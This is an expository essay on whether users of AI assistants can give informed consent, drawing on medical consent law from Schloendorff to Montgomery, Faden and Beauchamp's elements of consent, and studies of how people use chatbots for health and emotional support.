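# Informed consent for people who rely on AI assistants

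## What informed consent is and how AI assistants are used

Informed consent is permission given by someone who knows what it covers and is free to refuse. The term is used mainly in medicine and medical research, where doctors need consent before they operate on a patient and investigators need it before they enrol a volunteer in a trial. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a substantial intervention in a capable adult's body or private sphere is normally impermissible without her sufficiently informed and voluntary consent, even when it would help her and her doctors recommend it.

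An AI assistant is a conversational system that answers questions, gives advice or keeps people company. It is usually built on a large language model (a program that learns from a vast amount of text how to produce more). People ask assistants about symptoms, money and marriages, and they act on the answers. The companies that offer assistants (providers) have users accept terms when they start. Whether that acceptance comes close to informed consent depends on what informed consent requires, which the courts worked out in two stages.

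### From permission to information

The older rule was against battery, which the LSU Law Center defines as harmful or offensive touching without permission. Battery can be both a crime and grounds for a civil suit. It does not require an intention to harm, so a doctor who forces beneficial treatment on an unwilling patient still commits battery.

The classic statement comes from the Court of Appeals of New York, in *Schloendorff v. Society of New York Hospital* (1914). Mary Schloendorff entered the hospital in January 1908 with a stomach disorder, and a physician found a lump. By her account, she agreed to an examination under ether but said that there must be no operation. Surgeons removed a tumour while she was unconscious. Gangrene then developed in her left arm, and she lost some of her fingers. The doctors disputed her story, but the court had to take it as true on appeal. Judge Benjamin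 Cardozo classed the wrong as trespass rather than mere negligence, because an adult of sound mind has "a right to determine what shall be done with his own body". Schloendorff still lost, because she had sued the hospital and the court held that only the surgeons could be liable for what they did. *The Craze for Legal Proceedings* (2025), an article in the journal *Health Matrix*, notes that scholars have questioned the case's standing as a symbol of patient self-determination.

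This rule protected a patient from an operation she had refused. It did little for a patient who had agreed to one without knowing its dangers. According to the LSU Law Center, doctors historically had to tell patients what they would do but could leave out the risks.

In 1957 a California appellate court went further in *Salgo v. Leland Stanford etc. Bd. Trustees*. Martin Salgo had cramping pains in his legs, and his surgeon suspected a blocked aorta. To find the block, a hospital team anaesthetised him, injected a fluid that shows up on X-rays into his aorta through a needle in his back, and took pictures. He woke the next morning with his legs permanently paralysed. His doctors admitted that they had not explained the possible dangers. Justice Bray wrote that a physician is liable if he withholds facts "necessary to form the basis of an intelligent consent", and that he may not play down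 known dangers to get the patient to agree. The legal scholar Jay Katz, quoted in LSU Law Center's *Informed Consent*, dated informed-consent litigation from this decision.

A jury awarded Salgo $250,000, which the trial judge cut to $213,355. The hospital and the surgeon appealed, and the appellate court reversed the judgment because the trial judge had misdirected the jury about inferring negligence from the injury itself, a separate issue from disclosure. The passage on disclosure was guidance for the retrial. Bray worried that a list of every remote risk might frighten a nervous patient out of a fairly safe operation, so he allowed doctors some discretion in what they said, provided that it was consistent with "full disclosure of facts necessary to an informed consent". He did not explain how a doctor could leave out risks and still make full disclosure. Later courts, in *Canterbury v.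 Spence* and *Montgomery v. Lanarkshire Health Board*, measured disclosure by what a patient would want to know.

### The four elements

Writers on medical ethics usually break informed consent into parts. Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, a chapter of their book *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*, report wide agreement on five: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence, and the act of consenting. The first four determine whether the act counts as informed consent. Disclosure means giving a person the information that the decision requires. Understanding, or comprehension, means grasping that information and how it applies to oneself. Capacity, often called "competence" in older literature, is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. Voluntariness is freedom from coercion, manipulation and other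 controlling influence.

Suppose a surgeon proposes removing part of a teacher's thyroid gland because of a small, slow-growing tumour, and the teacher signs the consent form. The operation could damage a nerve that controls her vocal cords, and with this kind of tumour she could reasonably wait and have regular scans instead.

A patient's signature on a consent form looks the same whether or not her consent is valid. For example, an operation might carry a risk of nerve damage that could affect her voice. If the surgeon mentioned neither the nerve nor the option of waiting, disclosure failed. If he mentioned the nerve only by its Latin name and she thought he was warning her of a sore throat, she had the disclosure but didn't understand it. If he explained everything well, but she had taken a strong sedative an hour earlier and couldn't keep the two options in mind long enough to compare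 them, she lacked capacity then, though she may well have had it the next morning. If she was clear-headed and understood the risk to her voice, but signed because her brother had threatened to throw her out of his house if she refused, her consent was informed but not voluntary.

Disclosure is the easiest of the four to check and probably the least fundamental. Faden and Beauchamp point out that a physician about to undergo a procedure she already knows well can give informed consent without being told anything. On this view, disclosure matters because it usually produces understanding. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes consent forms that list so many serious risks that readers take in less. This may be a reason for doctors to shorten the list. If that seems wrong, disclosure must have some further purpose, such as making doctors accountable for what they said.

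Faden and Beauchamp insist that calling someone incompetent means nothing unless one names the task. The same patient may have the capacity to decide about a simple, low-risk procedure but not a complicated one. Capacity also comes in degrees, but a rule about who may consent needs a cut-off, and where to put it is partly a moral judgement.

### Two senses of consent

Faden and Beauchamp's more important contribution is the claim that people use "informed consent" for two different things.

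In one sense, informed consent is an autonomous authorisation. A patient gives it if she intentionally authorises a professional to do something, with substantial understanding and substantially free from control by others. Her understanding need only be substantial, because requiring complete understanding would make consent impossible. Authorising something is more than going along with it. A child who submits to a spanking from the school principal has not given permission for it, and many patients submit to doctors in much the same way. To authorise something, a person must knowingly hand over her own authority to act and take on some of the responsibility for what follows.

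In the other, institutional sense, consent is informed if it satisfies the rules that a hospital, regulator or court applies. These rules mostly govern the conduct of the person seeking consent, and an institution must be able to check compliance with them.

A person can authorise a procedure without giving legally valid consent, and the reverse is also possible. Faden and Beauchamp imagine a nineteen-year-old who understands the risks and decides, after long discussion, to give a kidney to her twin sister, in a state where nobody under 21 can consent to surgery. She has authorised the operation, but her consent is legally void. For the reverse case, they cite a North Carolina statute under which a signed form was valid if a reasonable person would have understood the disclosure, even if the actual patient had not. Under the same statute, even a patient whom nobody had informed had validly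 consented if a reasonable person, once informed, would have agreed. The teacher who thought the nerve warning meant a sore throat could have given valid consent under such a law.

Evidence suggests that doctors had largely settled for the institutional sense of informed consent. *Informed Consent*, an encyclopedia entry (Beauchamp and Faden, 1995), cites a 1982 survey in which only 26 percent of American physicians said that informed consent had something to do with a patient giving permission or agreeing to treatment. Most seem to have thought it meant telling patients things. Hospital staff called getting the signature "consenting the patient".

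Institutional rules are still useful, because a hospital cannot see what each patient is thinking. Faden and Beauchamp accept that the rules must also take account of cost, efficiency and patients' welfare, but they propose judging them by the authorisations they produce. Other things being equal, one set is better than another if it yields more real authorisations, turns away fewer people who have truly authorised, and lets through fewer who have not. Anyone who defends rules that stray far from this standard carries the burden of proof.

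Some philosophers think that the standard asks too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their argument that a doctor who explains a treatment clearly has done his part, even if the patient doesn't make the effort to understand, because she has had a fair chance to decide well. But if the doctor notices that she has misunderstood a crucial risk, most people think he should try again, and this is hard to explain if he owes her only a fair chance. The dispute matters for any service whose users could have read the terms but mostly did not.

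Faden and Beauchamp resisted extending the term beyond medicine and research. They granted that people authorise appliance repairs and bank withdrawals every day, but held that no significant document had used "informed consent" so broadly. Applying the four elements to AI assistants is therefore an argument by analogy, and no existing doctrine requires it. The argument's strength depends on how closely using an AI assistant resembles receiving medical care or taking part in research.

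### How people use assistants

In early December 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had more than 1.2 billion weekly users by its own count, over 100 million of them paying, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* reports that an OpenAI product lead had earlier said weekly users grew by about 200 million in two months, and that people who once came mainly for writing and coding help had moved into finance and health questions. He did not give percentages for either subject.

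The best evidence of what people discuss with AI assistants comes from studies of the conversations themselves. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues, 2026) summarises two of them. In about a million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to July 2025, practical guidance made up 28.3 percent, writing 28.1 percent, seeking information 21.3 percent, and relationships and personal reflection 1.9 percent. Anthropic's study of a million conversations with its assistant Claude, from March and April 2026, classed roughly 6 percent as personal guidance, meaning that the user wanted a view on what to do next. Health and wellness accounted for 27.2 percent of these, or about one in sixty of all the Claude conversations, and relationships for 12.3 percent. Neither breakdown, as summarised in the paper, has a separate figure for legal or financial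 advice, though some of both presumably falls under practical guidance.

Surveys of people give much higher numbers than counts of conversations.

| Who was asked | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US adults (Stade and colleagues) | Using a language model for mental health support | 24% |
| US adults (Ueda and colleagues) | Using AI tools for mental health support at least weekly | 35% |
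| People with an ongoing psychological condition (Rousmaniere and colleagues) | Having used AI chatbots for psychological support | nearly 49% |

Much of the gap arises because some figures count conversations and others count people. If someone asks for help with a hundred e-mails and once about a divorce, only about one percent of their conversations are emotional, but a survey still counts them as a person who has used AI for emotional support. The surveys also disagree with each other. One reports a higher rate of weekly use than another reports for use of any frequency, and their questions differed ("AI tools" covers more than language models). A quarter of American adults is a reasonable rough estimate.

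Bernaerts and colleagues ran their own survey in Belgium from October 2025 to March 2026. About 40 percent of the 181 first-year psychology students who signed up had used a chatbot for mental health support. Of those 73 students, 96 percent had used ChatGPT, which was not designed for that purpose, and 90 percent used free versions. Most rarely used chatbots for support. The most common reason for using one was that it was always available, and nearly half found it easier to talk to than a person. These students are hardly typical of the public, so the 40 percent figure may not hold for other groups.

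New users see little information before they start using an assistant. Signing up typically takes an e-mail address or an existing account with a company such as Google, and often a date of birth. A line of text links to the terms of service and a privacy policy, and says that by continuing the user accepts the terms, which limit the provider's liability. Near the box where the user types, a disclaimer says that the assistant can make mistakes. The provider doesn't ask what the user wants the assistant for or check whether the user opened either document, and the record of consent is the same whether the user read everything or nothing. In Faden and Beauchamp's terms, this is a very pure form of institutional consent.

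### Where the clinic and the assistant differ

Bray allowed doctors discretion because he thought each patient "presents a separate problem" and a doctor must put the patient's welfare first. Both reasons assume that a clinician is in the room, can see when a patient is frightened or has misunderstood, and can start again. No clinician is present when someone uses an assistant, and users who have a clinician may not tell them about it. Of the Belgian students who were or had been in psychological treatment, 83 percent had not told their therapist about the chatbot.

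Salgo's doctors also had one procedure to explain, on one date, with dangers that specialists could list. The provider of an AI assistant can't explain the risks that specifically at sign-up, because neither the provider nor the user knows which questions will come. The same conversation can start with a question about a recipe and end with one about chest pain. Asking for the user's consent again before every risky answer would be closer to medical practice, but it would make the conversation strange.

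Scale makes the personal approach even harder. If ChatGPT really gained about 100 million users a month in the autumn of 2026, no provider could have spoken with each of them in person, so software had to deliver any explanation. This might have some advantages. Software can repeat an explanation as often as a user needs, and a provider, unlike a surgeon, can test one explanation on a large number of people before settling on it.

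The product also changes after the user has agreed to it, and the original consent may not cover the change, just as consent to one operation doesn't cover a second. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced agents called dots, which run all the time and act without a prompt. They check a user's connected email and calendar for changes the user may have missed. Mediasat reports that on December 2 the company said dots had reached the $20-a-month Plus plan. Someone who subscribed to that plan a year earlier, for a chatbot that waited for questions, now has agents that act unprompted on the same subscription.

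## What a user of an assistant would be consenting to

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes consent as one agent agreeing to something another does to her, under a certain description. For example, a patient who agrees to have her appendix out consents to the surgeon's act under the description "removing the appendix."

An AI assistant is harder to fit into this pattern. Suppose a man who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks an assistant which painkiller to take for his back. It recommends ibuprofen, which makes dangerous bleeding more likely in people on warfarin. He takes it for a week and ends up in hospital with a bleeding stomach. The man typed the question, read the answer, bought the tablets and swallowed them himself. If he consented to anything when he signed up, it must have been something the provider did.

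### Four candidates

A user might be consenting to the risk of acting on wrong answers. The provider supplies answers knowing that some will be wrong. The closest medical parallel is a prescription. A doctor who prescribes ibuprofen doesn't touch the patient, but the patient could reasonably complain if the doctor never mentioned the risk of bleeding, so a duty to warn people doesn't require bodily contact. It is less clear that a patient who follows a prescription is consenting to something the doctor does, rather than just taking advice.

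The word "consent" fits the use of the man's data better. The provider may store his conversation and train later models on it, whether or not he ever buys the tablets. This is more like research on patients' records than treatment. Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, note that "consent for medical AI" can mean consent to the treatment itself or the lawful processing of health data, and that the two overlap but are not the same. A user doesn't accept the risk of bad advice by letting a provider keep his conversations.

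Providers also influence their users by choosing how warm, flattering or persistent an assistant is, which can change what people believe and feel. Psychotherapy is the obvious comparison, since it also works through talk. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) argues that even well-informed people may be unable to give informed consent to the influence of social robots, which imitate human social behaviour. These robots trigger social instincts that, according to the paper, knowledge does not suppress. In one experiment it cites, participants doing a series of dull tasks knew they could stop at any time, but nearly half obeyed when a robot urged them to continue.

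Berzuk and colleagues stress that people respond more strongly to a robot in the room than to a character on a screen, so the finding may not apply to a text assistant. But an assistant can have months of conversation to influence someone. Influence alone doesn't seem to require consent, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that most people accept public health advertisements and nudges that nobody asked them about, but would condemn a clinician who mocked a patient's smell to get him to quit smoking. An assistant that replies to one person about his own troubles is closer to the clinician.

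The last thing a user might be consenting to is a continuing relationship. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) interviewed six people who used language models for mental health support and ten mental health professionals. One of the users, a woman with a disability, first used ChatGPT for administrative tasks. After her parent died in an accident, she moved on to "very personal conversations" with it. Surgery involves nothing like this. Psychotherapy is somewhat similar, but a therapist and a patient normally know from the first session why they are meeting.

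### The argument for a duty

The argument that providers owe users something like informed consent, and not just a sale on stated terms, rests on three claims: the provider knows far more than the user, users depend on the assistant for serious decisions, and the user bears the harm when an answer is wrong. Comparing the assistant with a search engine, a medical handbook and a human adviser such as a pharmacist makes each claim easier to judge.

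The provider does know more, but its knowledge is mostly statistical. It can test an assistant on thousands of medical questions and estimate how often the answers are wrong. It doesn't know that this answer about ibuprofen is wrong, and normally nobody at the company reads the answer before the man does. A pharmacist could know both that ibuprofen is risky with warfarin and that this customer takes warfarin. A handbook's publisher knows better than its readers how carefully the authors checked the text, but every reader gets the same page, so one pharmacist who notices a mistake can report it for everybody. Koliou and colleagues point out that a language model may answer differently when someone repeats or rephrases a question, which makes its mistakes harder for outsiders to catch. A search engine's operator keeps its ranking methods secret, but the user can at least see whether a page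 comes from a hospital or from a company selling supplements.

In this respect the provider is more like a drug manufacturer than a surgeon. It could tell users how the assistant performs in general and which subjects it handles badly, but it can't warn them about each bad answer because it doesn't know which ones are bad.

The claim about dependence needs more qualification. As the small share of Claude conversations that seek personal guidance suggests, most use probably involves no serious decision. People also look up symptoms with search engines and in handbooks. The difference is in how much work they have to do afterwards. A handbook's entry on ibuprofen lists blood thinners among the drugs to avoid with it, and the reader has to realise that this applies to him. A search engine gives him a list of pages to choose from. An assistant, like a pharmacist, gives him one answer about his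 own case, and he may well stop looking. (A search engine that prints a generated answer above its links does the same, and should count as an assistant for this purpose.)

A few users depend on an assistant in the stronger sense that they have nowhere else to go. The woman Tang and colleagues interviewed said that without ChatGPT she wouldn't have a full social calendar, but would just be more alone and more sad.

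When an assistant gives bad advice, the user usually bears the harm, as does someone who follows a misprinted dosage table or a pharmacist's bad advice. Unlike an assistant, though, a pharmacist can lose their licence. Sometimes the harm falls on someone other than the user. If a landlord asks an assistant whether his boiler needs a safety check and it wrongly tells him no, carbon monoxide may poison his tenant. Nothing the landlord agreed to when he signed up could count as the tenant's consent.

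Even if all three claims are true, the conclusion doesn't follow unless an assistant differs in some relevant way from a product such as a used car. A used-car dealer also knows more than the buyer, who depends on the car to get to work and could be hurt if the brakes fail. Yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in most commercial transactions, unlike in medicine, the law doesn't require sellers to disclose everything relevant and check that the buyer has understood it.

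Berzuk and colleagues offer a candidate from tort law, the law of civil wrongs outside contract. Writing mainly about Canada, they explain that courts impose extra duties on people, such as doctors and lawyers, who have special knowledge of the other party or influence over them, and also on some businesses that profit from a risk they create. A bar must take steps to protect its drunk customers because it makes money from drinking that weakens their judgement. An assistant that invites people to describe their problems and then advises them resembles the lawyer more than the car dealer, while one designed to keep lonely people talking may resemble the bar.

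So the provider plausibly owes its users more than a car dealer owes a buyer, but this might not be a duty to obtain consent. Berzuk and colleagues also recount *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the classic case of a woman who drank ginger beer from a bottle and then found a decomposed snail in it. The court held that the manufacturer owed consumers a reasonable standard of safety, and asking them to consent to contamination would not have been a substitute. Likewise, a provider that could easily stop its assistant from recommending ibuprofen to people on warfarin should do so before it asks anyone to accept the risk. Consent is relevant, if at all, to the errors that remain after the provider has taken reasonable care.

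### The objection that nothing is invaded

The main objection to a duty to obtain consent is that reading an answer invades nobody's body and violates nobody's rights. Consent makes surgery permissible when it would otherwise be battery. If a provider does nothing wrong by displaying a paragraph about painkillers, there is nothing for consent to make permissible, and a clear warning should be enough. A medical example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports this objection. A doctor who performs an intimate examination without consent commits a serious wrong, but one who checks a mole on a patient's cheek for signs of cancer from across the desk might not violate informed consent. Showing someone text on a screen seems even more innocent.

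The best reply draws on Manson and O'Neill (2007). *Rethinking informed consent in bioethics* treats consent as a communicative transaction in which a person waives obligations, prohibitions or rights in a controlled and specific way. For example, a patient who consents to an operation waives the surgeon's obligation not to cut her, but only for that operation. Bodily invasion matters because there is a strong obligation not to do it, but people have other obligations too. In discussing the book, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists deceit, coercion and exploitation alongside assault among the wrongs that consent requirements guard against, and a provider could deceive, coerce or exploit people without touching them.

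This makes it possible to ask of each candidate which obligation the user would be waiving.

It is fairly clear which uses of a user's data require consent. If a provider must keep a conversation private, it needs the user's permission before its staff read the conversation or its engineers train a model on it.

An assistant doesn't need permission to influence a user through ordinary persuasion, such as recommending vegetables, because this breaks no obligation. Deception does break an obligation, but users sometimes waive it. For example, a woman who asks a companion chatbot to play a devoted boyfriend has agreed to hear "I missed you all day" from a system that did not miss her. Her permission covers the role-play, but presumably not using the boyfriend to sell her a more expensive subscription.

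An honest mistake by a carefully built assistant breaks no obligation either, so the man on warfarin has nothing to waive, and the provider should instead warn him that mistakes can happen. He would have something to waive if the provider offered advice to a lower standard than he was entitled to expect. People who go to a dental school for cheap fillings can validly consent to treatment by students if the school tells them that the dentists are students. A provider could ask for similar consent, but it would first have to admit that it owed a higher standard. Whether a user can give up the right to sue over the result is a separate question about liability.

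A user doesn't waive anything at the start of a continuing relationship with an assistant. A woman who asks for help with a form doesn't release the provider from any obligation by coming back the next day. If anything, the provider's obligations grow as she relies more on the assistant.

Manson and O'Neill's account therefore answers only part of the objection. It shows that consent can matter without an incision, but not which obligations providers have. A critic who thinks providers have very few can accept the account and still conclude that users have little to consent to. The account may also require little disclosure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Manson and O'Neill for an argument that patients need not be told of, or understand, any particular risk, so long as they can readily get the relevant information if they suspect abuse. A provider could claim to meet that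 standard by publishing a long technical report that almost no user opens.

The objection is still right that most uses of an assistant need no consent. Someone who wants a recipe or a politer e-mail is like a patient having blood drawn. The nurse may not force the needle on her or exploit her ignorance, but doesn't have to explain the remote risks of a clean needle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the need for fuller consent grows as an intervention becomes riskier, more private, more disputed in its values, or more important to the person's life. It also grows if the practitioner has a conflict of interest and nobody supervising him. Several of these factors are strong in a conversation about whether to stop taking an antidepressant, and would be even if the provider had no commercial interest in the answer.

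### Consent, notice, contract and warning

People often use "consent" for several weaker things that a provider can obtain or supply more easily.

| | What the user does | Is her understanding necessary? | Can she take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Nothing | No | There is nothing to take back |
| Warning | Nothing, though she may act differently | Only for it to be of use to her | There is nothing to take back |
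| Contractual assent | Accepts the terms | In theory | Only as the terms or the law allow |
| Assumption of risk | Goes ahead in spite of a known danger | Yes, of that danger | She can stop running the risk |
| Informed consent | Permits the provider to do something | Yes | Normally, at any time |

Berzuk and colleagues explain that, in theory, a contract requires a "meeting of the minds", in which all parties understand the essence of what they are agreeing to. In practice, contract law also expects buyers to inform themselves, and many consumer contracts are take-it-or-leave-it. A parent who thinks her child needs a particular robot accepts the company's terms because the alternative is no robot. Courts have struck down some of these contracts as unconscionable but mostly let bad bargains stand. The sign-up screen of an AI assistant is also a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Clicking "accept"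 may create a contract, but it is weak evidence that the user permitted anything in particular.

Contractual assent is also harder to withdraw than medical consent. Someone who has sold a car can't change her mind the next day, but a patient who has agreed to an invasive procedure can normally still refuse it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that consent in medicine may be partly about keeping control over what happens, as well as authorising it. If so, a user who can't delete her history or switch off a feature lacks some of the control a patient has, however well she understood the terms.

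Under the legal defence of assumption of risk, a person who knew of a danger and chose to face it may lose a claim for the resulting injury, even if nobody asked her permission. Berzuk and colleagues quote a remark that consent "transforms the brawl into the boxing match". A boxer accepts being punched, but he hasn't accepted an opponent with a horseshoe in his glove. Similarly, a user who knows that assistants make mistakes has accepted ordinary mistakes, but it would be a stretch to say he has accepted a defect that the provider knew about and hid.

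The interviews by Tang and colleagues show how easily people confuse these ideas. The woman with a disability told them, "We definitely need as close as informed consent". She suggested forcing new users through a brief explanation of how the system works and what it can and can't do. One clinician wanted users to learn the signs that the tool was starting to harm them, and compared this to the label on a medication. This would be a warning, because users would not be asked to agree to anything. Another clinician said she tells all her patients that she must act if she fears they will kill themselves. This is much closer to consent as Manson and O'Neill understand it, because a patient who keeps talking after hearing this has accepted a specific exception to confidentiality.

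Tang and colleagues were studying how people react when an assistant refuses a request, and the interviewees had volunteered for a follow-up to a survey of 53 people. The interviews therefore show what some people with a strong interest in the subject want, but don't show how common that wish is. Another user gave a reason to doubt the medication label as a model. He was annoyed when an assistant told him to see a doctor, and compared it to the advice on a packet of headache pills to seek medical help if the pain lasts more than three days. He estimated that "approximately zero" people rush to the emergency room when that happens.

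### How long one act of consent lasts

One open philosophical question listed in Dougherty's *Consent* (2021) is what determines which actions a person permits when she consents. If people consent to acts under a description, a natural answer is that the permission lasts as long as the description fits. The hard part is deciding which changes matter. Courts judge disclosure by asking whether a reasonable person would attach significance to the information, and that test seems a sensible guide here too.

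Replacing an assistant's model changes the assistant but not its purpose. Koliou and colleagues warn that a language model's performance can change between software releases, and recommend that hospitals record the version and reassess the model after important updates. A user who accepted the old model's error rate has no obvious complaint if the new one makes fewer mistakes in every subject. But if the new model is better at programming and worse at questions about medicines, the man on warfarin should be told.

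People who use companion chatbots want more from them than fewer mistakes. Berzuk and colleagues describe how one such chatbot, Replika, lost the ability to hold erotic conversations in 2023. Users were so upset that the company posted information about suicide prevention, and it later restored the feature for those whose "relationships" were already established. Asking users to consent again would have been an odd remedy, since a user who refused the change could hardly have kept the old version running herself. Advance notice and a gradual transition might have helped her more.

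Adding memory is a clearer case for asking for consent again. A user who thought each conversation was separate may have mentioned a miscarriage in one and a job application in another. Once the assistant can combine them, the provider is using what she told it in a way her earlier agreement didn't cover. The same is true when agents begin to read a subscriber's e-mail and act without a prompt. In both cases the provider knows when the change will happen and can ask beforehand.

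A user can move from asking an assistant about recipes to writing about grief without any clear date when the change happened. The software and the terms may stay the same while the user's purpose changes, but the user's original permission then covers much more. A woman who let the provider train its models on her questions about soup has, on paper, also let it train them on what she wrote the week her father died, though she could reasonably say she never agreed to that.

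Asking for consent before every sensitive message would probably be a bad solution. Manson and O'Neill argue that consent can't be fully specific, and that more specific consent isn't always ethically better. At the other extreme, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that bioethicists usually disapprove of a patient's general consent to whatever the doctor thinks appropriate. It mentions a possible compromise, which is to sort interventions into broad categories and require stronger consent for the more intrusive ones. For an assistant, this could mean giving a short explanation and a real choice when a user first discusses medication, or starts returning every night to talk about a death. The provider would have to monitor conversations closely enough to notice these changes, and some users would mind that more than not getting an explanation.

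Consent also depends on how the assistant asks for it. *Can You Meaningfully Consent in Eight Seconds?* (Seymour, 2023) examined voice assistants such as Alexa, which had begun to ask aloud whether outside services could use a person's data. Most assistants prompted the user again after about eight seconds of silence, which put people under pressure to answer. Listeners could not tell whether the assistant's own system or an outside service was speaking. Users could grant permission by voice but could not revoke it that way. A text assistant can wait as long as the user likes, and it could easily let her withdraw a permission in the same conversation where she gave it.

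## How much must be disclosed: the reasonable-patient standard

A provider that wants to inform its users properly can't tell them everything, so it has to choose what to disclose. Doctors have the same problem. Courts can judge a doctor's disclosure by what doctors customarily say, what a reasonable patient would want to know, or what the particular patient would want to know.

The teacher with the small thyroid tumour shows how these standards can require different disclosures. Suppose most surgeons don't mention a slight risk of hoarseness. Under the professional standard, her surgeon may leave it out. Under the reasonable-patient standard, he must mention it, because a reasonable patient who talks to thirty children all day would want to know. Suppose also that she sings in a choir, has told nobody at the hospital, and would rather keep the tumour than lose her top notes. Under a purely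 subjective standard, the surgeon must warn her that she could lose them, even though he has no way of knowing that she sings.

### How the courts moved away from custom

In 1972 most American courts that recognised a duty to disclose still applied the professional standard. The classic rejection of it came that year from the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., in *Canterbury v. Spence*. Jerry Canterbury was a nineteen-year-old FBI typist with severe pain between his shoulder blades. His neurosurgeon, William Spence, suspected a ruptured disc and told him he needed a laminectomy, which removes the back part of a vertebra. Canterbury didn't ask much about it. When his mother asked whether the operation was serious, Spence replied "not anymore than any other operation." The day after surgery Canterbury fell out of his hospital bed, and a few hours later he couldn't move his legs. Nine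 years later he still needed crutches and was incontinent.

Spence testified that paralysis could be expected in about one percent of laminectomies, even without a fall. He thought it bad practice to tell patients this, because it might scare them away from surgery they needed or upset them enough to keep the surgery from succeeding. The trial judge ended the case before the jury could consider it, and the appeals court ordered a new trial.

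Judge Robinson doubted that doctors had any real custom about disclosure. Patients vary too much, and doctors who testified to a custom might only be giving their own opinions, so a habit of saying nothing could be mistaken for a professional rule. More fundamentally, the decision whether to take a risk belongs to the patient, and judging what he needs to know often takes no medical skill. The patient also shouldn't have to ask, since he may know too little to do so, or be too intimidated or ashamed.

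Robinson also rejected a purely subjective standard. It would be best for the patient, but the doctor would have to guess at private concerns. He settled on a test of materiality. A risk is material if a reasonable person would be "likely to attach significance to the risk or cluster of risks" when deciding about the treatment. The test puts that person in the patient's situation, as far as the doctor knows it or ought to. The doctor must also cover the alternatives and what is likely to happen without treatment. (At the second trial, the jury found for Spence anyway.)

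The High Court of Australia's *Rogers v. Whitaker* (1992) dealt with a much smaller risk. Maree Whitaker had been almost blind in her right eye since an injury at age nine. Christopher Rogers, an eye surgeon, advised her that an operation would improve the eye's appearance and probably restore significant sight. He operated competently, but her left eye became inflamed in response and she lost all sight in it. This reaction, sympathetic ophthalmia, occurred about once in 14,000 such operations, and slightly more often after an injury like hers.

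Whitaker had questioned Rogers "incessantly" about possible complications. The day before the operation, she asked whether her good eye could be covered to protect it. She never asked whether surgery on one eye could harm the other, and some doctors believed that only this exact question would have required a warning. The court found that opinion "curious" and upheld an award of more than $800,000. It held that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would.

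The UK Supreme Court followed in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery was diabetic and just over five feet tall. Diabetic women tend to have large babies with broad shoulders, and they have a 9 to 10 percent risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's head comes out but the shoulders get stuck. Her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, didn't mention this risk, although Montgomery had said more than once that she was worried about the baby's size. McLellan considered the risk of grave harm very small. When shoulder dystocia occurs with diabetic mothers, about 0.2 percent of cases result in nerve damage to the baby's arm, and less than 0.1 percent in cerebral palsy or death from a trapped umbilical cord. McLellan also believed that women who heard about the risk would all ask for caesareans, which she thought were not in their interest.

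Montgomery's baby got stuck during delivery and was starved of oxygen in the twelve minutes it took to free him. He was left with cerebral palsy and a paralysed arm. The Scottish courts ruled against her because a responsible body of doctors would also have said nothing about the risk. The Supreme Court reversed them and adopted the Australian test, adding that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of reasonable alternatives. The Scottish judges had concentrated on the tiny risk of grave injury to the baby, but the Supreme Court considered the much larger risk of an emergency that is frightening and dangerous for the mother too, and the caesarean that would have avoided it at very little risk.

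The court held that materiality "cannot be reduced to percentages". It also depends on what the harm would do to the patient's life, how much the benefits of treatment matter to her, and what the alternatives are. The size of the risk alone would certainly not predict the outcomes of these three cases and five others cited in *Canterbury*:

| Undisclosed risk | Chance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Baby's shoulders sticking (*Montgomery*) | 9–10% | Disclosure required |
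| Death, paralysis or other injury (*Bowers*) | 3% | Disclosure required |
| Loss of an eye (*Yeates*) | 1.5% | Doctor not liable |
| Loss of hearing (*Scott*) | 1% | Disclosure required |
| Paralysis (*Canterbury*) | About 1% | Left to the jury |
| Perforated oesophagus (*Starnes*) | 1 in 250 to 1 in 500 | Doctor not liable |
| Inflammation that can blind the only good eye (*Rogers*) | About 1 in 14,000 | Disclosure required |
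| Aplastic anaemia, a failure of the bone marrow (*Stottlemire*) | 1 in 800,000 | Doctor not liable |

The courts applied different standards, which may explain why a 1 percent risk to hearing required a warning and a 1.5 percent risk to an eye did not.

### Carrying the standards over

If courts measured an AI provider's disclosure by industry custom, a line saying that the assistant can make mistakes would be enough, because that is what providers usually show. Robinson's worry about custom is more serious here because a few companies can easily read each other's terms and settle on whatever wording protects them best. Doctors at least had a regulator that set a higher standard. When McLellan kept quiet in 1999, the General Medical Council's guidance was already broadly in line with the rule the Supreme Court later adopted.

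The one-line disclaimer is also rather like Spence's answer to Canterbury's mother. She could learn from his answer that the operation carried the usual dangers of surgery, but not that it might paralyse her son. Likewise, a man on warfarin can't learn from "can make mistakes" whether the assistant often gets questions about drug interactions wrong.

Under a reasonable-user standard, the provider's duty to disclose would depend on how likely an answer of that kind is to be wrong, how much harm a wrong answer could do, and what alternatives the user has.

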